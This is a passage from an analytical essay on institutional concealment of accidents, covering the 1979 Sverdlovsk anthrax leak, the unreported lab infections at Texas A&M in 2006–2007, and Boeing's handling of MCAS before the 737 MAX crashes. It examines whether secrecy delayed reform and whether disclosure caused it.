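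In 1980 the CIA asked Meselson, who had campaigned for years against biological weapons, to review its evidence. He found the Soviet explanation at least possible and decided that someone would have to go to Sverdlovsk to settle the matter. Letters listed in the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology* record his attempts to arrange a visit. He wrote to a Soviet official in July 1983, but the official withdrew after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. He received another refusal in May 1986 and an invitation that August, though only to Moscow.

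Over four days in Moscow, Meselson questioned Burgasov, Nikiforov, Yampolskaya and an epidemiologist, Ivan Bezdenezhnykh. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records what they told him. According to their account, fodder was short after a wet summer, so the authorities let private owners buy a feed supplement made from slaughterhouse waste. One 29-ton lot came from a plant at Aramil, outside Sverdlovsk, where workers had kept no record of sterilisation times and had moved raw and sterilised material in the same wheelbarrows. The lot went on sale on 25 March, and the first animal fell ill on 29 March. Owners slaughtered sick animals and sold the meat privately. Nikiforov also showed Meselson 14 colour photographs from autopsies, with bleeding in the intestines.

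Joshua Lederberg, an American biologist and Nobel laureate, heard the Soviet case in Moscow that October. In a memo, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance* (1986), he dismissed the émigrés' testimony as mostly hearsay and judged the Soviet account "very likely to be true". He still thought the United States should press Moscow about secret weapons work, but without citing the epidemic as evidence.

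In April 1988 Burgasov, Nikiforov and a third doctor presented the Soviet explanation to more than 200 scientists and officials in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called it "plausible and consistent with what is known from previous outbreaks". He told Statecraft that he had merely written down what the Russians said and should have made clear that he did not necessarily believe it, but in the article he endorses the account as plausible in his own voice and urges the US government to review its version. He also testified to the Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. The CIA did not change its position, and called its May 1988 assessment of the presentations "The Deception Continues".

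### Why capable outsiders believed it

The Soviet doctors' account was false, though most of its details were true. The table compares what they told Meselson with the findings of the 1994 study.

| The Soviet doctors' account | Later findings |
|---|---|
| 96 people fell ill and 64 died | Close: at least 66 died |
| The outbreak began on 4 April | Correct |
| Sheep and cattle south of the city had anthrax | Correct, but the villages were downwind of Compound 19 |
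| The largest cluster was at a ceramics factory | Correct, but the factory was also downwind |
| All the dead had intestinal anthrax | False: autopsies pointed to inhaled spores |
| No military personnel fell ill | Misleading: five reservists who attended classes at an army base died, and ten people on the official list of the dead lived in military compounds |

The account also contained embarrassing admissions about careless factory workers and lax veterinary inspectors, so it did not look like propaganda. Anthrax was common among local livestock, with 156 recorded outbreaks in the region between 1949 and 1978, and infected sausage had reportedly killed 27 people in another Soviet city in 1927.

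Inhaled anthrax spores can lie in the lungs for weeks before causing disease. Experiments on monkeys showed this in the 1950s, but those trying to explain the Sverdlovsk outbreak overlooked the results until the 1990s. According to textbooks, inhaled anthrax made people ill within about a week, so a single passing cloud of spores did not seem to explain why people kept falling ill for six weeks. Contaminated meat seemed a likelier source because it can be refrigerated and infect someone later.

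The American case had weaknesses too. It relied heavily on second-hand reports, some of which falsely reported an explosion and a military takeover of the medical response. An American physicist who had worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April 1979 noticed nothing unusual. The US government was also accusing Soviet allies of spraying a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and Meselson had helped to show that the samples were bee droppings. That gave him good reason to distrust its claims about Sverdlovsk, though it was weak evidence about what had happened there.

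His own material contained clues to a leak. In 1980 he noticed that four of the villages with sick animals lay in a straight line, and thought that a highway might explain it. In Moscow he noted that no two patients came from the same household, which is odd for a disease that families supposedly caught from shared meat. The doctors explained the near absence of children by saying that families kept the meat for the adult who did the heaviest work. He also recorded black, dead lymph nodes around the lungs as well as the intestines, but in his 1988 article he mentioned only those draining the intestines. None of these observations proved a leak, and he could not follow them up without visiting the city or examining the autopsy material himself.

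### The evidence that settled it

Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, performed autopsies during the outbreak. The KGB seized records, but tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies survived, and Grinberg has said that he secretly preserved evidence. In 1992 the pathologists showed Meselson's team slides of tissue from between the lungs, where the lymph nodes had damage characteristic of inhaled anthrax. Abramova and Grinberg published their findings in 1993. The findings disproved the claim that all the dead had caught anthrax from meat, but did not show where the spores came from, since people can also inhale spores from hides or wool.

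To find the source, the team needed to know where the victims had been. Larisa Mishustina, a member of the Russian parliament, supplied an official list of 68 dead, which the government had compiled from KGB records to compensate their families. Meselson's wife, the medical anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families. The team checked names against gravestones, hospital lists and the pathologists' notes. It removed three people whose tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, bringing the total to 66.

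Home and work addresses were available for 66 patients, including some survivors. Nine lived and worked well away from the affected part of the city, but five of them had attended classes for army reservists at Compound 32, the base next to Compound 19. A diary showed that the classes began at 8.30 on Monday 2 April and that the men went home each evening. If they caught anthrax there, it must have been during the day that week.

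The team therefore mapped where each patient had probably been during the day that week, putting most workers at their workplaces and pensioners at home. The map placed 57 of the 66 in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked outside it. Of the remaining six, a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker had jobs that could have taken them into it.

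Livestock died along the same line. Six villages had cases of animal anthrax. The farthest, Abramovo, was 50 kilometres from the compound, and the first confirmed deaths there were two sheep on 5 April.

As a last step, Meselson and colleagues checked the wind records. Only a wind from the north-north-west, at about 330 degrees, could have carried spores along the line of human and animal cases. Koltsovo airport, ten kilometres east of the ceramics factory, had reported wind direction every three hours. Between the reservists' arrival and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along that line only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. It came from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of reports for the rest of the month. They concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April.

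A Russian official had objected that a leak from the compound should have caused far more cases close to it than farther away. The team answered with a standard model of how a plume spreads. In the model, the dose at the centre of the plume falls by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and three kilometres downwind. But the plume also widens and reaches more people, so the total dose across its width falls by a factor of only four. A leak would therefore be expected to cause cases three kilometres away.

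The same model gave an estimate of how much anthrax had escaped. In a workshop at the ceramics factory, 2.8 kilometres downwind, anthrax killed about 2 per cent of the workers. The calculation assumed that 8,000 spores would kill half of the people who inhaled them. Experiments on 1,236 monkeys suggested that susceptibility varies widely, with a slope of 0.7 *probits* (roughly, standard deviations) for every tenfold change in dose. A death rate of 2 per cent is 2.05 standard deviations below the 50 per cent midpoint, which corresponds to 2.05 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9, tenfold reductions in dose, from 8,000 spores to about nine. For a worker to inhale nine spores, about four billion had to leave the compound, with a total weight of only a few milligrams. A second calculation, which assumed a higher lethal dose and no variation between people, gave a release 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

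Meselson's estimate of the amount released is the most disputed part of the study. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated that up to ten kilograms escaped, and William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons programme, said he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure. The amount seemed to matter because the treaty allows defensive research, which might account for a gram but hardly for ten kilograms. Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, asked why Moscow went to such lengths to hide a research accident. The question was fair, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later described the work at Compound 19 as industrial production. A leak of a gram would not rule out industrial production, since a large plant with a failed filter can still release a small amount.

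### Thirteen years

The Russian public began to hear the truth in 1990, when Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness allowed the weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* to blame a military accident and call for an inquiry. Other papers followed. Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, told President George Bush privately in February 1992 that the Americans had been right about Sverdlovsk. On 27 May 1992 he told a Moscow newspaper that the KGB had admitted that "our military development was the cause". When asked why he had never spoken up, he said that nobody had asked him.

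The concealment lasted 13 years, counting from the accident to this interview. It could be counted as nine months, since *Posev* had roughly the right story in January 1980. But that report was anonymous and gave a false death toll, and some of the best-qualified people in the West believed the detailed denial that contradicted it.

The collapse of the Soviet Union did the most to end the concealment. Openness under Gorbachev let Russian journalists ask questions, but it also led to the misleading presentations of 1988. After the collapse, Meselson's team could enter the city, the government released the victims' names, and Yeltsin had personal reasons to speak, because about a dozen articles had questioned what he knew. Alexander Pashkov, a local journalist who investigated the accident, gives the same explanation: "Why did all this become known? The collapse of the Union."

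Yeltsin's statement was weak evidence by itself. He offered no documents, and by September the chairman of his own committee on biological disarmament was publicly doubting it. The pathologists had kept physical proof when they could not expect to use it. The foreign investigators contributed least to the disclosure, since they arrived in June 1992, after Yeltsin had spoken. But because of their study, the evidence for a leak no longer depended on any politician's word, which became important once Russian officials began to deny the leak again.

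### A programme that moved and then hid

No known reform made the programme safer as a whole while the accident was secret. Yeltsin said that Andropov had told Ustinov to scrap the facilities, but that the military moved the laboratories to another region. Wampler and Blanton identify a new plant at Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan, which could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Moving production reduced the danger to Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people, but the new plant was meant to replace the lost output, and it produced a strain three times as lethal. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed about 60,000 people. Claim (a), that nobody reformed anything while the matter was secret, is much better supported here than at Goldsboro.

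On 11 April 1992 Yeltsin decreed that Russia would comply with the treaty, an order that might count as reform. He said that he had banned the programme and sent experts to stop the work. The decree came six weeks before his public statement, so the statement cannot have caused it. American pressure and two years of Russian press coverage may have helped, but the same new government both issued the ban and admitted the accident. Sverdlovsk therefore gives little support to (b), the claim that disclosure causes reform.

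The ban did not fully work either. Scientific American cites declassified material showing that the Russian military hid what remained of the programme from its own civilian leaders. In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to allow visits to one another's biological sites. Teams visited several civilian facilities, but the governments never agreed on terms for visiting military ones. No foreign group has visited the three Defence Ministry institutes that worked on biological weapons. The clean-up went further in newly independent Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which let international scientists watch as workers neutralised many tons of material containing spores. An American team inspected Stepnogorsk in 1995.

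Yeltsin had also promised larger pensions to the victims' families in April 1992. As of 2001 they had apparently never received them.

Officials resumed their denials while Yeltsin was still in office. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the Defence Ministry said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, although the government's own list of the dead included five residents of Compound 19. He argued that a single release would have killed all its victims within days, repeating the earlier mistake about incubation. He also claimed that experts had found four strains of anthrax in the victims, too many for one leak. In 2016 scientists published the full genetic sequence of the bacteria from two victims and found them identical, with no sign of genetic engineering. This result does not support his claim, though two samples cannot rule out other strains in other victims.

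After Vladimir Putin came to power, the official position became that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme. Yevstigneyev had said that sabotage meant to discredit the institute was the most likely of the three explanations he tested by computer. By 2021, a version of this theory that blames Western agents had gained support in Russia.

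## Unreported infections at Texas A&M University, 2006–2007

In 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University fell ill with brucellosis, and blood tests suggested that three other workers had picked up the bacterium that causes Q fever. The US government treats both bacteria as potential weapons, and federal rules required laboratories to report such exposures immediately. The university reported nothing for about a year. Texas A&M answered to an outside regulator that had inspectors and could have it fined, whereas at Goldsboro and Sverdlovsk the governments that might have demanded the facts were themselves keeping them secret. The Texas A&M case therefore tests what a legal duty to report achieves.

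### The duty to report

*Select agents* are germs and toxins that the US government considers a severe threat to people, animals or plants. Congress ordered the first list in 1996, but the early rules covered only transfers between laboratories. In autumn 2001 anthrax spores sent through the US mail killed five people, and the government discovered it did not know how many laboratories held anthrax. A 2002 law therefore required every institution that possesses a select agent to register with the government and its workers to pass a security check. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) oversees the agents that threaten people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) oversees those that threaten animals and plants. By 2007 the list had 72 entries.

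The reporting rule in force in early 2006 appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2005). Under the rule, which did not mention illness, a laboratory that discovered a release causing "occupational exposure" had to notify the CDC or APHIS immediately by telephone, fax or email. The notice had to include the number of people "potentially exposed", the hazards, and the laboratory's response. A written form was due within seven calendar days of the discovery, according to instructions from APHIS/CDC.

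An institution could be fined up to $500,000 for each violation. The CDC also inspected laboratories at least every three years, using standard checklists, document reviews and staff interviews. Sushil Sharma of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, thought this method depended on honest reporting. He told a House hearing in October 2007 that inspectors would not find an incident if people kept it to themselves (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Germs, Viruses, and Secrets*, 2008).

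### One illness and three blood tests

GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007) gives the fullest account of the infection. On 9 February 2006, researchers used a sealed chamber to expose mice to airborne Brucella, a bacterium that causes abortions in livestock and prolonged fever in people. A scientist who normally studied tuberculosis helped them run the chamber and afterwards climbed inside to disinfect it. She had a doctorate and had directed another laboratory for five years, but nobody had trained her to work with Brucella. Her respirator gave good protection against tuberculosis, which people usually catch by breathing it in. But Brucella can also enter through the eyes, and her protective glasses did not fit tightly. Investigators concluded that she was infected through her eyes.

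CDC inspectors made a routine visit on 22 February, 13 days later, and found only minor problems. GAO's conclusions fault them for failing to notice that a worker had become "exposed and ill". This is unfair because, by GAO's own chronology, she did not fall ill until late March, and nobody at the university knew at the time of the visit that anything had happened. The Q fever results did not exist then either. GAO more fairly criticises the inspectors for missing unauthorised experiments and people entering the laboratories without permission.

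The scientist's physician first thought she had flu. When she did not recover, a specialist found an unknown microorganism in her blood, and she remembered the experiment. The Texas public health laboratory confirmed brucellosis on 16 April, 66 days after the exposure (GAO miscounts them as 62). According to the CDC, the infection might have reached her central nervous system or the lining of her heart if she had not connected her illness to the experiment. Brucellosis seldom passes between people, so the people she met in those weeks were in little danger, but the same delay with a more contagious germ could have started an outbreak.

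The Q fever results came in the same month. The university regularly tested the blood of people who worked with the bacterium, Coxiella burnetii, and three of them had raised antibody levels, which suggests that they had been exposed to it at some time. None became ill, but only about half of infected people show any symptoms.

### How the infections came out

In November 2006 GAO investigators visited the university as part of a study of high-containment laboratories and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. All the key officials who knew about the incidents were in the room, but none mentioned them.

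By then the university may already have received a request for the records. The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin, was looking into laboratories that hoped to host a new national biodefence centre. Its press release, *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever)*, dates the group's first requests to October 2006. The group used the state's freedom of information law to request records including the minutes of biosafety committees. Universities that receive federal money for genetic engineering research must have such a committee, and many have extended its work to all dangerous germs. According to Sharma, the university had documented the exposure, but it came to light only because an outside group was willing to obtain and read the records.

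The university reported the Brucella infection to the CDC in April 2007, and the Sunshine Project made it public the same month. Accounts differ on which came first. Representative Bart Stupak, who chaired the hearing, said the university reported the infection only after the group had published it on its website, whereas GAO attributes the university's decision to report to the group's demands for records. In either case, the records requests led the university to notify the CDC.

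The American Veterinary Medical Association's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* reports that CDC inspectors were at the university from 16 to 18 April and that the agency stopped the university's Brucella work on 20 April. The inspectors also found clinical records showing the raised Q fever antibodies. According to GAO, the university filed the required form about them on 24 April. However, the Dallas Morning News (2007) reported on 27 June that the CDC was still waiting for documentation of the Q fever case. GAO's version seems more likely because it gives an exact date and GAO had investigated both sides, but the two accounts still conflict.

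The public learned of the Q fever results in late June, when the Sunshine Project released more documents. On 30 June the CDC ordered the laboratory to stop all work on select agents. A spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad suspension (CIDRAP News, *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*, 2007).

| | Brucella infection | Q fever exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 9 February 2006 | March 2006, according to one report |
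| Discovery | 16 April 2006 | April 2006 |
| Notification of the CDC | April 2007 | 24 April 2007, according to GAO |
| Disclosure | April 2007 | Late June 2007 |
| Detection lag | 66 days | About a month, if the March date is right |
| Concealment interval | About 12 months | About 14 months |

Campus Safety Magazine's *CDC Temporarily Halts Bioterrorism Research at Texas A&M* gives the March date, which is uncertain because an antibody test cannot show when a person was exposed. If GAO's date of 24 April is correct, the regulator already knew during the last two months of the Q fever interval.

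### The university's explanation

Eddie Davis, the interim president, told staff in July 2007 that the university had believed it had to report only confirmed illnesses. This cannot explain its failure to report the Brucella case, because that illness was confirmed on 16 April 2006 and, even under the university's interpretation, the written form was due a week later. Davis conceded that the university should have reported the case sooner.

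The explanation is somewhat more convincing for Q fever. The rule covered releases that caused an exposure, and a laboratory that has only a blood test result may not know of any release. One of the workers had recently arrived from a clinical laboratory in China where the bacterium was present. Another claimed to have been exposed to it many years before and to have had high readings ever since. Experts told GAO that such results are hard to interpret and that many of the tests had not been properly validated. CDC officials still believed that the exposures had happened at Texas A&M, but they agreed that the rule's terms needed clear definitions and began drafting guidance.

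Even so, the text does not support waiting to report until someone falls ill. A laboratory that waits cannot state how many people were "potentially exposed". Waiting for symptoms would also miss about half of all Q fever infections. The CDC objected that delay could endanger the worker's life and, if the disease is contagious, other people's lives.

The university's doubts about the blood tests also came late, so they do little to explain why it said nothing in 2006. According to GAO, the doubts arose from conversations with the workers after the university had filed the form in April 2007. For a while the university reported every new raised result to the CDC. Then it told the agency it thought a raised result should count as an exposure only once symptoms appeared, and it stopped reporting raised results without symptoms.

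The November 2006 meeting is even harder to excuse. GAO's investigators had asked about exposures, without limiting the question to illnesses or reportable events. By then the officials knew of a worker who had been both exposed and ill.

The university may have avoided a prompt report because it would have drawn attention to other violations. It later admitted that the infected scientist was not authorised to work with Brucella and that the laboratory was not cleared for the experiments, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). Soviet officials had a stronger motive of the same kind, because they had a treaty breach to hide at Sverdlovsk.

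There is also evidence of incompetence. The university's biosafety officer was an industrial hygienist with no training in biosafety, who had taken the job when his predecessor retired. He was also deputy to the official responsible for select agents, but he told GAO he did not know what that role required. He said he had investigated the Brucella case and written a report. The copy GAO received was dated 17 June 2006 but discussed incidents from 2007, and the university never explained the discrepancy. The officer may have updated an old document without changing the date, or someone may have backdated a new one.

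Davis also said that Texas A&M went beyond the practice of other laboratories by testing workers' blood for Q fever at all, a point that deserves more weight than his reading of the rule. If so, a reporting duty that begins with discovery gives laboratories a reason not to test, because a laboratory with the same exposures and no testing would have had nothing to report and would have stayed out of trouble.

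### What changed at the university

Almost nothing suggests that the university reformed its programme while the infections were secret. The one possible exception is a change to the practice of climbing into the chamber to disinfect it. The Dallas Morning News reported that documents obtained by the Sunshine Project show the university had changed this procedure by June 2007, but it is unclear whether it did so before or after the case became public. If it did so before, that would count against claim (a), that nobody reformed anything while the matter was secret, though the change affected only one task.

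The state of the laboratories in July 2007 counts much more heavily in favour of (a). A team of 18 CDC investigators spent five days there and wrote a 21-page report. As CIDRAP News summarised it:

- in at least seven instances, people without approval had access to select agents;
- staff who worked with Brucella had not had the proper blood tests;
- three vials of a select agent were missing;
- an aerosol chamber for animal studies opened directly into the research laboratory;
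- the safety manuals said too little about the germs that people were handling.

The investigators also found raised Q fever antibodies in 17 per cent of the personnel who had been in laboratories where researchers studied the bacterium, AVMA reported. The infected scientist had gone into the chamber without proper training, authorisation or eye protection. More than a year after her diagnosis, the university still had poor control over who entered its laboratories and what they wore.

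Disclosure then forced the university to make changes, because the CDC would not lift its suspension until they were complete. Davis promised to correct the faults and hoped to resume research by the end of 2007, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M chief vows to fix biodefense lab problems* (2007). In February 2008 the laboratory was still waiting for a CDC follow-up visit. The case is good evidence for (b), the claim that disclosure causes reform, because the CDC acted within days of the first report, gave the unreported exposures among its reasons, and made reopening depend on specific repairs.

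On 20 February 2008 the university announced that it would pay $1 million, a sum its new president, Elsa Murano, had offered to restart the research sooner. CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) reported that this was the largest penalty yet for select agent violations. It exceeded the $837,000 that the government had imposed on ten other institutions combined. But government lawyers had counted more than a dozen violations, for which the maximum penalty would have been over $6 million. Murano said biodefence work made up 1 per cent of the university's yearly research spending of $570 million, so the fine equalled about two months' spending on that work, and the suspension had by then lasted nearly eight months.

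Edward Hammond, who had run the Sunshine Project, doubted that a million-dollar fine would deter anyone and thought publicity was the worse penalty. He was probably right, but this weakens the case for relying on exposure, because a laboratory that fears publicity more than a fine has a good reason to report only what it expects others to find. GAO lists bad publicity and trouble with funders among the suspected reasons for not reporting, along with a common belief that an infected worker is almost always to blame.

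### What changed nationally

Congress took up the case in October 2007, at a hearing that Representative Joe Barton believed was its first on the safety of the country's biological laboratories. Richard Besser of the CDC said that inspectors would interview more kinds of laboratory worker, and that the agency would make more return visits to check that laboratories had corrected their faults, instead of relying on paperwork. The agency also planned to review biosafety committee minutes and occupational health records. The Brucella exposure and the Q fever results had been documented in records of this kind.

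The evidence that the Texas A&M case led to the wider reviews is weaker, because it was only one of the reasons for concern. Four federal departments had agreed to set up a task force on biosafety, and the CDC was to commission an outside review of its programme. But in June 2007 lightning had cut off power to a new CDC laboratory, and in August foot-and-mouth disease had appeared on farms near laboratories at Pirbright in England. The number of American laboratories at the highest level of containment had also grown from five before 2001 to 15, counting those under construction or planned. No federal agency knew how many laboratories there were at the next level down, where the Texas accident happened.

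GAO's main structural criticism in 2007 was that federal oversight was fragmented and relied largely on laboratories policing themselves. GAO repeated this in nearly the same words in July 2014, after the CDC's own staff had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

The reporting duty has become somewhat clearer. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3* page, which explains the current form, an occupational exposure is itself a release. This makes it harder to argue that a laboratory has nothing to report unless it can identify an escape. The page does not specify whether a raised antibody level is enough to show an exposure.

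### How many incidents go unreported

Reports to the CDC rose in 2007. The agency received 105 reports of theft, loss or release between 2003 and 25 September 2007, and according to Stupak more than a third of them came in 2007. That means at least 36 in under nine months, compared with at most 69 in the previous four years, or about 17 a year. Laboratories may have started reporting incidents they would previously have left unreported.

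The rise in reports has other possible explanations. The number of laboratories was growing, and some of the reports may have come before the news from Texas broke in April. Texas A&M may also account for part of the rise, since for a time it reported every raised antibody result. The number of reports doesn't show whether laboratories were having more accidents or were more willing to report them.

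Most of the reports described minor events or false alarms. The CDC confirmed three releases and no thefts or losses. It identified the releases from illnesses in five workers and considered none of them a threat to the public. By these figures, harm from select agents was rare, but a count that depends on illness will miss infections without symptoms.

Other records suggest that the official count was too low. KentWired's *Texas A&M failed to report safety problems in lab, documents show* reported in 2007 that the CDC knew of 15 exposure incidents since 2006. The Sunshine Project found nine more accidents, four of which involved exposures, in committee minutes from other high-containment laboratories, according to CIDRAP News. Those laboratories did not necessarily break the law, because some of the accidents may have involved germs that are not on the list.

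The limits of the select agent list are another reason to expect undercounting. In 2007 the list left out tuberculosis, dengue fever, hantavirus and SARS, so laboratories did not have to report accidents with these to the select agent programme. Other rules covered some of these accidents, for example if the work involved genetic engineering. Sharma told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that a privately funded laboratory that handled no select agents might need only a building permit, and that the federal government might not know it existed.

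GAO's experts could not say whether Texas A&M was an unusual case or a typical one that happened to become public. Discovery of the infections depended on a state records law, written minutes, and a small group, the Sunshine Project, that was willing to read them. The group suspended operations in February 2008, the same month the university agreed to pay.

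## Boeing's MCAS software, 2012–2020

In 2012, a test pilot at Boeing, the American aircraft manufacturer, reacted dangerously slowly to a simulated fault in new flight-control software called MCAS. Boeing did not tell the regulator. It had no legal duty to do so, unlike Texas A&M University, which broke a legal duty to report. MCAS later played a central part in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board.

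Most of the evidence about Boeing's internal discussions comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Democratic staff wrote the report without Republican colleagues and were plainly angry with Boeing and the FAA, but they cite the documents in detail and concede several points to Boeing.

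### Why the 737 MAX had MCAS

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320 and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. It decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737, which dated from 1967. The 737 sits low, and the previous generation's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up.

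This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. When the MAX's nose was raised, engine thrust could push it higher. In a steep, fast turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt less resistance as they pulled the control column back, which the rules did not allow.

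Engineers considered attaching small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem. Boeing then chose software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the tail's horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots could raise the nose again, but as long as the false reading continued, MCAS could push it back down. To stop the cycle, they had to flip two cutout switches, which removed power from the stabiliser's motor, and then adjust the stabiliser with a hand-turned wheel.

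Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker. It took readings from at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, with limited power. The pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

### How MCAS became more powerful

MCAS on the MAX was originally designed to work only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline passengers would rarely experience. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016 the two senior managers of the MAX programme approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at those speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

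Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the two managers, later told committee staff that he had not known MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers.

Some of those engineers had questioned the safety of MCAS. In December 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect it. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, another asked what would happen if the sensor reading was wrong. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. A third asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. He was told that it probably wasn't, except that pilots who kept struggling against MCAS could gradually end up with the stabiliser far out of position,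 which he called a "large mistrim". This happened to the pilots of both aircraft that crashed.

These exchanges are evidence of bad engineering more than of concealment. The people who dismissed the questions seem to have believed their own answers, and Boeing could not have disclosed a danger that its staff had convinced themselves did not exist. The 2012 simulator test is different because Boeing recorded the alarming result and kept it on file.

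### The ten-second test

In November 2012 Boeing tested in a flight simulator how pilots would cope if MCAS activated when it should not. One test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic" because the aircraft gained too much speed to recover.

According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, certain failures count as catastrophic in certification if pilots take at least ten seconds to counter them, and the manufacturer must then build in specific safeguards. Boeing eventually assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, which helped to put the fault in the less severe "major" category.

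Boeing had some grounds for assuming that pilots would respond in four seconds. FAA guidance used the same figure, and another pilot in the 2012 sessions had reacted faster. Boeing's own document described about four seconds as typical and more than ten as slow. But an airliner also has to be safe with slower crews, and one slow response from a professional test pilot should have prompted more tests. In an email about the sessions, one employee asked a colleague whether pilots would respond quickly enough given training and knowledge of the system, and the colleague thought more analysis was needed. Boeing later kept MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so airline crews had neither the training nor the knowledge that the employee had assumed.

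Between July 2015 and June 2018 Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six versions of an internal document on MCAS's requirements. At least four people who knew of it were *authorised representatives*, Boeing employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, or that Boeing told airlines or pilots. The FAA depended heavily on these representatives, having delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure".

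Boeing replied that it was not required to share the documents. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure agreed that no rule had required Boeing to share the test result, but called its silence "inconceivable and inexcusable" and argued for a legal duty to disclose. The silence was still concealment, since the FAA and the pilots had a strong interest in knowing the result. However, a regulator could not have punished Boeing for it as the CDC punished Texas A&M.

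### Out of the manual

Boeing played down MCAS mainly because of the cost of training. It wanted pilots of the older 737 to switch to the MAX after a short course on a computer, without flight simulator training. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have had to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA had required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 and held options on 191 more, so between $200 million and nearly $400 million was at stake.

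In May and June 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call the new software. Their record of the problem begins, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". They noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. An authorised representative approved the plan.

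On 30 March 2016, about three hours after the managers had approved the more powerful version, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. Boeing argued that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which described the old version better than the new one. The official had not heard of the redesign and agreed. Despite the timing, the committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew of the redesign.

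The FAA provisionally approved the computer course in August 2016 and estimated that it would take two hours. In March 2017 the chief technical pilot wrote to colleagues that Boeing would confront any regulator who tried to require simulator training. He also talked at least one foreign airline out of using simulator training.

In September 2020 Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS. It said employees had repeatedly described MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, by name and as a new system. It also said that it had told the FAA many times that MCAS now worked at lower speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in flight tests. In its report, the committee largely accepts that regulators, and even some airlines, knew of MCAS. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, therefore exaggerated when he told reporters that Boeing staff had agreed in 2013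 never to talk about MCAS outside the company (quoted in CBS News, *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*).

A panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the certification found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another, and that the certification documents did not make clear how far the software could move the stabiliser. The FAA could therefore have been told about MCAS many times without understanding it.

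The pilots knew much less. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee in 2019 that the company had wanted to give them what they needed to fly the aircraft, without unnecessary detail about its systems. This is a sensible aim for a manual, but the 2013 notes show that cost was also a reason for telling pilots less.

### An alert that did not work

The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, so more than 80 per cent of the fleet did not have a working alert. Boeing blamed its supplier, but it had tested the software itself in July 2015 and missed the fault.

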